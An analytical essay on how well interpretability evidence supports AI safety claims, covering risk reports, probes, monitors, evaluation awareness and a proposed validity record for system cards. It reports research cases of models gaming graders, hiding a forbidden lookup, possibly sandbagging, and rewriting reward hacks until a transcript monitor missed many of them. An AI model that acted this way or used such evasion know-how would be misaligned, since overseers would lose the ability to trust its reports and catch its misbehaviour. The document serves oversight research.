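Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) sets out a more formal argument with eight main claims, none of which mentions a model's internals. One claim is that a model is very unlikely to have severe, unnoticed misalignment that pervades its behaviour. Anthropic supports this claim with experience of earlier models, experiments with deliberately bad training processes, how it trained the models in question, and its alignment assessment. If Anthropic used findings about internals as it did in April, they would enter the argument mainly through the alignment assessment.

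Anthropic says that each of these makes such misalignment "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely", so the stronger conclusion depends on combining them. As an invented example, suppose the odds of such misalignment start at 1 to 4 (20%) and each of the four lines of evidence halves them, which brings them to 1 to 64 (about 1.5%). If the alignment assessment turned out to be worthless, the odds would be 1 to 32 (about 3%). If the same discovery also discredited the experience with earlier models, because Anthropic had assessed those models in similar ways, the odds would be 1 to 16 (about 6%).

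Evaluation awareness could cause this sort of shared failure, and Anthropic lists among the report's limitations that such awareness may be more common than the company believes. It could also affect another of the eight claims, that the models are unlikely to have strong covert abilities. In April, Anthropic acknowledged that Mythos Preview could probably recognize some tests of its covert abilities as tests, and that the company couldn't rule out deliberate underperformance.

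The Mythos 5.1 card in September gave a rise in the misalignment rating from "very low" to "low", but the August report had already included that rise, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

Outside reviewers had little chance to test any premise about the model's internals. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report, and METR calls the review relatively lightweight. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review, but it redacted nothing, and METR changed none of its conclusions. Reviewers in this position can find gaps in an argument but can't check whether a steering vector did what the developer reported.

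### Interpretability in safety cases

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposes that developers use safety cases for decisions such as whether to deploy a system, and that regulators use them to check compliance. Safety cases are useful partly because writing out an explicit argument tests the developer's reasoning. They can include interpretability evidence, such as a probe result, but do not require it. Behavioural tests and physical security, such as a locked server room, can also support their claims.

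*The Promise of White-Box Tools for Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, from the safety research organisation FAR.AI, gives model internals a much larger role. It describes a model that becomes misaligned, deceives its evaluators and then does harm after release, for example by poisoning the training data of later models. A reliable lie detector would catch many such deceptions during evaluation. Developers could then correct the training and try again, instead of having only one chance.

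This is an attractive argument with two clearly stated conditions, that the detector is reliable and that the evaluations are otherwise comprehensive. Current detectors aren't reliable enough, since they often miss kinds of lie that weren't in their training data. A lie detector also can't make up for an evaluation that never puts the model in the situation where it would misbehave.

In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" because each new level of AI ability adds complexity, which makes it hard to match the rigor of safety cases in aviation or nuclear power. Its early guidelines cover technical safeguards, operations and the investigation of misalignment incidents.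 OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, covers the stages from research to release and relies on sandboxes, alignment tests, monitoring and safeguards that block harmful actions. Neither document has a separate section on interpretability.

Probes are the first layer of OpenAI's monitoring. OpenAI tests that monitoring on recorded incidents and simulated attacks, and also audits current internal traffic. Such tests can show how much the monitoring misses. OpenAI therefore needs much less from its probes than FAR.AI would need from a lie detector, and has a more practical way to check whether they work.

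### Alarms and reassurance

People can treat a reading as an alarm and look more closely, or as reassurance that they can stop looking. These uses need different evidence because their errors have different consequences.

The table below uses invented numbers to compare two uses of an instrument. In the first, the instrument is an alarm. It is run on 10,000 transcripts, ten of which contain serious misbehaviour, and it wrongly flags 100 of the others. Reading a flagged transcript takes an hour, and catching a real case saves 100 hours of repairs. In the second, the instrument is used for reassurance, and a developer will skip a 500-hour audit if it finds nothing wrong with a model. One model in ten has a hidden problem, which the audit would certainly find and which would take 10,000 hours to deal with after release. The instrument never flags a sound model.

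| Share of problems the instrument detects | Alarm: hours saved overall | Reassurance: expected cost of skipping the 500-hour audit |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 791 | 110 hours |
| 50% | 395 | 526 hours |
| 20% | 98 | 816 hours |
| 0% | −100 | 1,000 hours |

At 50% detection, the alarm catches five cases and saves 500 hours, minus 105 hours spent reading. When the instrument is used for reassurance at the same detection rate, finding nothing lowers the chance of a hidden problem from 10% to 0.05/0.95, or 5.26%, and 5.26% of 10,000 hours is 526 hours. The alarm is worth having if it detects a little over 10% of cases, but the developer should skip the audit only if the instrument detects at least 53% of problems. A developer who doesn't know the detection rate can't tell which row applies, so "we looked and found nothing" isn't a good enough reason to skip the audit.

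The developer also learns quickly how often an alarm is false, because somebody reads each flagged transcript. Unflagged transcripts don't all get this review, so a missed problem can stay hidden until it does harm. An alarm is therefore fairly safe to try out as long as other checks continue. If staff stop sampling unflagged transcripts because they trust the alarm, they are using it for reassurance.

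The April update reports the sensitivity of a different kind of tool, the Claude monitors that read transcripts of Anthropic staff's work with Mythos Preview. The stronger version of one monitor flagged every synthetic transcript of dangerous or scheming behaviour and 93% of the cases in which Mythos Preview completed a hidden side task in one of Anthropic's tests. However, it caught almost no attacks that used the best strategy a METR staff member had found. Readers can judge the monitor much better with all three figures than with the first alone, but Anthropic gives no such figures for steering.

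Anthropic has also tested its whole auditing process on models it made misaligned on purpose. In its most recent exercise, it trained a model to put bugs into code only after working across several sessions with the same memory file. The audit missed this behaviour, but Anthropic's monitoring of model use detected it. In an earlier exercise, automated audits found 7 of 10 odd behaviours that researchers had produced with instructions in the prompt.

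A missed problem in a real model is harder to document, but Mythos Preview may be an example. Anthropic gave staff wide access to an early version in February, after it passed a 24-hour alignment review. The company later wrote that it hadn't been aware of the level of risk when it decided this. The review may have caught other problems, but passing it was weak evidence that the model was safe to use on the company's own systems.

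A probe that detects one problem may miss another. *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics* (Haralambiev, 2026) argues that probes work by finding a conflict between a model's true goals and the goals it states. A model that believes its harmful behaviour is right has no such conflict. The paper proves that if the model's beliefs are complex enough, no efficient probe can detect this kind of misalignment much better than chance. The proof uses triggers that resemble a pseudorandom function, whose outputs no efficient test can distinguish from random ones.

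Real models may contain nothing like those triggers, so the theorem describes a worst case. Haralambiev also demonstrates the blind spot on a simple task, with two models trained by the same reinforcement learning procedure. The informal argument doesn't depend on cryptography, because a lie detector has no deception to detect in a model that isn't lying. A developer who reports that a deception probe did not fire has given some evidence about deception, but hardly any about whether the model does harm for reasons it would openly state.

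### When the reading becomes a target

Acting on a reading can also make it less accurate. Anthropic calls this "Goodharting", after Goodhart's law, the rule that a measure stops being a good one when people start aiming at it.

This can happen even without training on the reading. Suppose a company trains 20 candidate models, four of which are deceptive, and a probe catches three of the four. The company discards those three, which cuts the share of deceptive models from 20% to 1 in 17, or about 6%. If the company then picks one of the remaining models and reports in its system card that the probe found no deception, that result adds no information, because all 17 have already passed. A reader who took it as a fresh check by a probe that catches 75% of deceptive models would wrongly put the risk at about 1.5% instead of 6%.

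Training directly on a reading puts its validity at greater risk, because each update can move the model towards whatever lowers the score. When researchers tried this in 2025 and 2026, some models became more honest, while others kept misbehaving in ways the detector missed. The outcome depended on the detector's accuracy and the training setup.

For Mythos Preview, Anthropic says it didn't train against any monitor that reads activations. This is important validity evidence, and more developers should report it. The company was less successful at protecting the model's written reasoning. A technical error exposed this reasoning to the code that calculates rewards in about 8% of reinforcement learning episodes, and some of the earlier training data had passed through filters with access to it. Anthropic thinks the error may have affected the model's ability to reason privately or keep secrets.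 Damage to the written reasoning also makes it a weaker check on internal readings.

Anthropic acts on what its monitors and audits find, so their results influence training indirectly. To limit the damage, it keeps three sets of data separate. When an audit finds a problem, researchers build a simple test that reproduces it and use that test, not the audit, to try fixes. The training data for the fix comes from a third source. This is sensible, but it protects the audit less well over many releases. If Anthropic keeps fixing whatever its audits find, the remaining problems will increasingly be ones those audits can't detect.

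One experiment in the update gives an idea of how quickly repeated attempts can defeat a monitor, though this monitor reads transcripts, not activations. Anthropic took examples of reward hacking that the monitor reliably caught and asked Mythos Preview to rewrite them to be less noticeable. With one attempt, the rewrites lowered detection rates by between 1% and 60%, but Anthropic would still have treated every hack as a severe problem. With up to 50 attempts, and with the monitor's reasoning visible between rounds, about 40% of the hacks fell below the threshold for a severe problem. Anthropic considers the second test unrealistically harsh because the company doesn't train against the monitor, but the test would be much more realistic for a developer that did.

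Publishing the details of an instrument can weaken it too. Anthropic left known gaps in its monitoring out of the public update, partly so that future models wouldn't train on the description or find it by searching. It acknowledges that these protections depend to a significant extent on secrecy. That is a fair reason to withhold instructions for an attack, but it doesn't apply to most of the evidence readers need. For example, knowing a probe's false-positive rate on ordinary transcripts would do little to help a future model evade it.

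### What the 29% figure means

Readers outside the company also act on these findings, often after seeing a single number in the press. Press accounts of Mythos Preview said the model secretly suspected it was being tested 29% of the time. That figure probably comes from the system card, where 71.3% of audit conversations contained no unverbalized awareness of being tested, leaving 28.7% that contained some.

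The card's 29% is the share of audit conversations with at least one turn flagged for test awareness. It doesn't support the claim that the model suspected a test 29% of the time, because only 7.6% of turns in those audits showed awareness. Longer audits of the same model would have produced a higher, more alarming percentage. If each turn independently had a 7.6% chance of a flag, 27% of four-turn conversations would contain at least one, and so would 55% of ten-turn conversations.

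The figure also doesn't describe ordinary use. The conversations were staged, and the same method flagged hardly any turns when staff used the model for coding. The word "secretly" is also too strong. The model didn't mention a test in those turns, but people leave most of their passing thoughts unsaid without hiding them.

A more accurate sentence would be: "In 29% of staged test conversations, an automated reading found at least one sign that the model saw the situation as a test, though the model didn't say so." This wording doesn't suggest that 29% of Anthropic's test results are false. The count doesn't measure whether the model behaved differently in those conversations.

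Under Messick's narrower rule, this misreading isn't evidence against the instrument, since the verbalizer would give the same readings however journalists described them. But Anthropic could have anticipated it, because a percentage of conversations is easy to mistake for a percentage of the time. Under the 2014 testing standards, test publishers should warn users about likely interpretations that the evidence doesn't support. A developer can prevent this one by printing the rate per turn in the same sentence.

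## What a validity statement in a system card should contain

A rate per turn would have prevented one misreading of the Mythos Preview figures, but readers still wouldn't have known how often the verbalizer was wrong or which version of the model it was used on. Developers could report such details in a short record next to each finding. The record below is a proposal that no developer or regulator has adopted.

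- Claim: one sentence, with its strength (decoding, use, state or safety).
- Construct: a definition, with at least one similar thing that doesn't count.
- Instrument and snapshot: the method, the layer and tokens it read, and the version of the model.
- Data: how many transcripts, how the researchers chose them, and how many they discarded.
- Evidence: a line each on content, response processes, internal structure, relations to other variables, and consequences.
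- Error rates: false alarms on ordinary transcripts and misses on known cases, with the number of each tested.
- Rival explanations that the evidence doesn't exclude.
- Use: the decision that the finding supports, and what would change if the finding were wrong.

The validity statement overlaps with the disclosure norm that Lin and Liu proposed for causal claims and with the Mechanistic Validity framework, but neither covers how people will use a finding.

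"Not tested" is an acceptable entry anywhere in the record, and Anthropic already writes some such entries. In one training episode, Mythos Preview had to complete a task without macros. It used them anyway and put an unused variable, No_macro_used=True, at the top of its script. The verbalizer's descriptions mentioned cheating detection, but Anthropic added that it hadn't tested whether this hidden reasoning about a grader affected what the model wrote, so readers know that nobody has shown a causal effect.

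### Minimum evidence for each strength of claim

The stronger the claim, the more of the record a developer should have to fill with results. This table is also a proposal.

| Strength | Minimum evidence | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Decoding | False alarms and misses on new kinds of example, including ordinary transcripts | Examples like the training set can hide a shortcut, such as the word "pretend" |
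| Decoding | The score of a control task or of a reader who sees only the text | A flexible instrument can learn almost any labels, or repeat what the transcript already shows |
| Use | Behaviour with the representation raised and lowered, at several strengths | A single strength can't separate a real effect from general damage |
| Use | At least 19 unrelated directions of equal size as controls | If the direction were no different from the controls, it would rank first only one time in twenty |
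| State | Cases where the state and its usual companions come apart | Otherwise "guilt" could mean apology or failure |
| State | A change in the reading when researchers change the state by other means, such as editing the prompt | Steering shows what a direction does to behaviour, not what makes it active |
| State | Different behaviour in the reported episode when researchers remove the state | The state has to explain what the model did on that occasion |
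| Safety | The same result on the released snapshot, in conditions close to real use | Representations and their effects can change during training |
| Safety | The share of known cases that the method catches, if the finding is reassuring | Finding nothing means little if the method would have missed the problem |
| Safety | Whether anyone trained or selected the model using the reading | A model can satisfy an instrument without becoming safer |

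A use claim needs the decoding evidence as well as its own, and a state claim needs its own evidence plus the evidence for decoding and use. A safety claim needs its own three rows plus the rows for whatever claim it depends on. The developer of a misuse filter therefore doesn't need to run steering experiments, because the filter depends only on decoding.

The record has no pass marks, because the acceptable error rate depends on the use, but it must include counts. Suppose a developer tries a method on 30 known cases and it catches them all. If the true miss rate were 10%, this would still happen about 4% of the time (0.9³⁰), so the developer can rule out a miss rate much above 10% but not one of 5%. Ruling out a miss rate above 1% would take about 300 cases without a miss.

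The 19 controls would probably take more compute than any other item. With the 200 audit scenarios Anthropic used for Opus 4.8, they would require 3,800 runs at a single steering strength. A developer that can't do that many runs could report three controls and describe the result as suggestive. Similarly, Anthropic could still publish the "guilt and shame" episode if it wrote only that a feature with that label was active.

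### The record filled in for two published findings

The first finding is the rate of evaluation awareness in Mythos Preview's audits. The second is a single episode from the system card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, a staged conversation covering months of simulated time with a user who relied far too much on the model. The model behaved well, declining to make major life decisions for the user and suggesting a therapist. According to Anthropic, the readouts suggested the model viewed the conversation as a graded exercise, although nobody had mentioned grading.

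The table uses only what Anthropic discloses in the two cards' white-box sections. "Blank" marks information a reader would need but can't find there.

| Entry | Mythos Preview: awareness of tests | Fable 5.1: the emotional-support conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Claim and strength | 7.6% of audit turns showed evaluation awareness, mostly unverbalized. State. | The model viewed the conversations as a graded exercise. State, hedged with "suggested". |
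| Construct | Awareness is "latent" when white-box methods suggest that the model thinks it is in an evaluation. *Blank:* a definition that doesn't mention the instrument. | *Blank:* what separates expecting a grade from recognising an artificial conversation. |
| Instrument and snapshot | Activation verbalizer, made from an earlier version of the model, reading the colon after "Assistant". *Blank:* layer; the snapshot behind the 7.6%. | Natural language autoencoder, reading an early snapshot at several tokens. *Blank:* layer; number of tokens read. |
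| Data | Audits, minus those whose scenario or system prompt mentioned evaluation or monitoring. *Blank:* number of turns; number of transcripts removed. | One conversation, found by a Claude investigator that mostly read transcripts flagged as concerning. *Blank:* number of transcripts examined. |
| Content | One example of wording that counted as awareness. *Blank:* the grader's full instructions; its agreement with people. | *Blank* |
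| Response processes | Steering against three test-related vectors increased some misaligned behaviour, in an early version and with slightly different scenarios. *Blank:* any test of the verbalizer's own readings. | *Blank* |
| Internal structure | A further 9.4% of turns were ambiguous. *Blank:* rates with reworded scenarios or a second verbalizer. | Similar readings at several tokens. *Blank:* results from rerunning or rewording the conversation. |
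| Relations to other variables | About 0.3% of some 2,700 staff coding turns showed awareness. A probe agreed only weakly. *Blank:* the correlation. | The conversation was in fact staged. Much later, the model briefly wondered in writing whether it was a roleplay or a consistency test. *Blank:* readings from real conversations. |
| Consequences | Anthropic never trained directly on feature activations. *Blank:* the same for verbalizer readings. | *Blank* |
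| Error rates | At most about 0.3% false alarms in coding. *Blank:* false alarms in tense real conversations; misses. | *Blank* |
| Rival explanations | Anthropic notes that false alarms could be more common when stakes are higher. *Blank:* others, such as a response to artificial-sounding text. | *Blank:* for example, that the readout describes the type of text and not the model's view of it. |
| Use | Part of the alignment assessment. *Blank:* the decision it supports. | Part of a check on whether the alignment assessment is reliable. Anthropic saw no sign of significant misalignment. |

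Anthropic could easily fill many of the blanks in the first record. It must know how many turns it graded and which layer it read, and it could add both in a line. It already answered another in its April risk update, where it wrote that it hadn't trained Mythos Preview against any monitor that reads activations. The false-alarm entry needs a range as well as a single figure. Seven flags in 2,700 turns are compatible with a rate between about 0.1% and 0.5%, or a wider range if the flags came from only a few transcripts.

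The construct entry is a bigger problem. Anthropic defines latent awareness by what its white-box methods suggest, so the methods can't be wrong. If a second verbalizer gave a rate of 15%, both figures would be correct. A better definition might be that the model represents its current conversation as staged by evaluators. A model that is only reading about an exam, or helping someone design one, would then not count.

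Anthropic also warns that the verbalizer's output can contain false details, but regards a concept as solidly supported if it appears there consistently, especially at several token positions. The 7.6% comes from readings at the colon before each reply, so readers can't tell how many of the flagged turns would pass Anthropic's test.

The strongest evidence in the Fable 5.1 episode is that the readouts described the conversation correctly. One called it "a self-contained synthetic conversation being evaluated", which it was. But a verbalizer could produce that phrase from signs of artificial writing in the text, regardless of how the model interpreted them. Anthropic makes a stronger claim in its list of patterns, where it describes cases like this one as the model acting "as if a hidden grader is checking its work". Good conduct towards a dependent user doesn't show this, because a model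 that expected no grader should behave the same way. Anthropic would have needed far less evidence to say only that readouts at several points in one staged conversation described it as a synthetic exchange under evaluation.

### What rules and norms already require

The closest existing standard is the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. Developers who sign it commit to evaluating models with "high scientific and technical rigour", which has three parts. Internal validity means the results are as accurate as scientifically possible in the test setting and free from methodological flaws. External validity means the results can be used as a proxy for the model's behaviour outside that setting. Reproducibility means the same data, code and conditions give consistent results.

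The chapter's examples of good practice, such as adequate sample sizes, controls for confounding variables, repeated runs under different conditions, and blind labelling, would improve most findings about model internals. But none of the three parts requires a developer to define the construct or justify a feature's label. The chapter does define deception as behaviour that systematically produces false beliefs in others. Under that definition, an active "deception" feature is at most evidence of deception, and a developer would still have to connect it to something the model did.

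Signatories also give the EU's AI Office a Model Report before they put a model on the market. The report must explain how they ran and scored each relevant evaluation, and include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each. It must also state foreseeable conditions under which the case for accepting the risks would no longer hold. The public may see much less, because signatories publish only a summary, and only where necessary to assess or reduce the risks.

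The chapter mentions a model's internals mainly when it covers access. Evaluation teams should get activations and gradients "as appropriate". Its examples of evaluation methods include benchmarks, red-teaming and models deliberately given a flaw, but not probes or readouts. The list isn't exhaustive, so the rigour requirement would probably apply to a probe result that a developer used to argue a risk was acceptable.

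CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, points out that the Code is voluntary. Developers can also show that they comply with the AI Act in other ways, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). RAND's *Preliminary suggestions for rigorous GPAI model evaluations* (2025) gives more detailed advice on rigour, covering benchmarks, studies of how much a model helps people, and practices that apply to many kinds of evaluation.

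American state laws require less detail. California's SB 53 requires developers to publish a transparency report with each new frontier model. According to the law firm DLA Piper (2025), the basic contents include the release date, the intended uses and a way to contact the developer. Large developers (annual revenue above $500 million) must also summarise their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, and how far outside evaluators took part. ZwillGen, another law firm, notes that a system card can serve as this report. A summary of results could include an interpretability finding, but the developer doesn't have to report its error rate.

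New York's amended RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 both take effect at the start of 2027. The three laws have nearly identical requirements, according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*. Illinois also encourages, but doesn't require, developers to match or exceed industry best practice in what they disclose, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*.

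The main difference is that Illinois requires audits. From January 2028, a large developer must hire an independent auditor every year to check whether it complies with the law's rules on safety frameworks, according to Wilson Sonsini. No other American AI law requires this, though DLA Piper (2026) reports that federal legislators have drafted a bill with a similar requirement and that Virginia is studying the idea.

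None of these laws singles out interpretability findings. A developer could bring its findings under the Illinois audit by promising in its safety framework to publish a validity record with each one. The auditor might then have to check whether the developer had kept that promise. In the EU, the AI Office chairs a group of the Code's signatories, which the European Commission describes as a forum for applying the Code coherently. This group could agree on a common format for validity records.

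### Objections to a reporting standard

Anthropic would have to write most of these statements, because it publishes most of the findings. A company that published a validity statement full of blanks might look less careful than a competitor that published nothing, and its lawyers might advise it to publish nothing too. If it did, outsiders would know less about frontier models than they do now.

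Two features of the proposal would reduce this risk. First, the evidence required depends on how a claim is worded, so a developer can avoid most of the work by making a weaker claim. Second, every developer could state in its system card whether findings from inside the model had influenced the release, even if the answer was no. Anyone comparing cards could then see which developers had not answered. Free Systems' *Model Cards* already makes such comparisons easier by turning 28 cards from nine developers into a set of trading cards, partly to help people find gaps in the reporting. Still, it would be a mistake for regulators to require the full record from developers who report internal findings and nothing from the rest.

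Some findings are also worth publishing before anyone has tested them properly. In one episode in the Mythos Preview card, the model accidentally ran too broad a database search, which returned the answer it had been told not to look up. It submitted the answer without disclosing this, and chose a confidence interval that would look "tight but not implausibly tight". Features related to avoiding suspicion were active at the time. Readers benefit from knowing this now, and the model's written reasoning supports the interpretation that it was trying to avoid suspicion.

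Filling in the record for such a case would take only a few minutes, because most entries would be "not tested". The greater danger is that an early finding loses its qualifications when someone summarises it. In the summary of the Mythos 5 card, Anthropic calls the model aware that its destructive actions are transgressive, but readers can't tell from the summary whether the evidence is a few readouts or a controlled experiment. Adding the strength of the claim in brackets would help.

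Some details in a validity record could help people or future models evade a monitor. The EU Code lets signatories remove material from public summaries if publishing it would weaken their safeguards, and a validity record should have the same exception. A developer could withhold the probe's training examples, its layer and its exact threshold. It could usually publish the overall error rate and the snapshot, but it might have to withhold a breakdown of misses, because attackers could exploit a gap such as a probe missing most attacks written in Welsh. The record should mark each withheld entry and name any outside body that has seen it.

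The objection that checklists become rituals is harder to answer, because critics such as Alexandrova and Haybron have described this happening in psychological testing. A developer could likewise report a high AUROC and paste the same rival explanations into every record.

Validity statements will sometimes become boilerplate, but this is less likely if they include raw material. A reader could quickly tell whether a feature's label was reasonable by reading five randomly chosen transcripts in which the feature was active. Developers could also ask someone who didn't make the finding to write the rival explanations. After a year, anyone could count the claims that developers had weakened while filling in their validity statements. If there were none, the statements were probably boilerplate.

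### Checking a record without the weights

Outsiders can check whether a record is complete and consistent, but not whether a number is correct if it depends on activations they don't have. *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (Americans for Responsible Innovation, 2025) quotes a passage from California's expert report on frontier AI that concludes "Transparency alone is insufficient" and calls for independent verification.

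How much an audit can establish depends on its scope. According to DLA Piper, Illinois's auditors will have access to all necessary materials while following the developer's security and confidentiality rules. Their job, however, is to check compliance with the framework requirements. An auditor could confirm that a company had run its deception probe as promised without finding out whether the probe detects deception.

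The EU Code goes further, because signatories should give qualified outside evaluators the same sort of access as their own teams. That can include activations "as appropriate", which leaves developers a lot of room to withhold them. The European Commission gives at least 20 business days as an example of enough time for most evaluations, while METR had ten with Claude Opus 5.5, through an API. Developers can also go without outside evaluators if the model is similar to one already judged safe, or if an early search finds nobody qualified.

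Developers reasonably worry that deeper access creates more opportunities for theft. A blind test would let them keep activations private. An auditor could write ten pairs of conversations matched for length, topic and drama, with one version in each pair that looks like a test and one that looks real. The developer would run its instrument on all twenty in random order and return only the readings. If the instrument can't distinguish the two versions, it has a 1 in 1,024 chance (0.5¹⁰) of scoring the test version higher in every pair. The developer might cheat by reading the conversations and adjusting the results, so the auditor should watch the run or choose the pairs on the day.

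Researchers can do much more with open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. Most of the experiments that exposed weaknesses in probes and sparse autoencoders used such models, including the experiments with random weights and different seeds. These experiments can show that a method can make a particular mistake, but not its error rate on Claude, because a probe or verbalizer has to be built for each model. A failure on several open models should make readers doubt a similar finding about a closed one until the developer has tested for the same failure. A success on open models is weaker evidence about a closed one, because the closed model may represent things differently.

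Developers could make this comparison more useful by running their own pipeline on an open model and publishing everything from that run. Anthropic could repeat its Mythos Preview comparison this way, using staged audits and public coding sessions. Outsiders could then add real conversations about crime, suicide or being replaced at work. If the verbalizer's output indicated test awareness as often in those conversations as in the audits, Anthropic would have good reason to run the same check on Claude before publishing another test-awareness rate.
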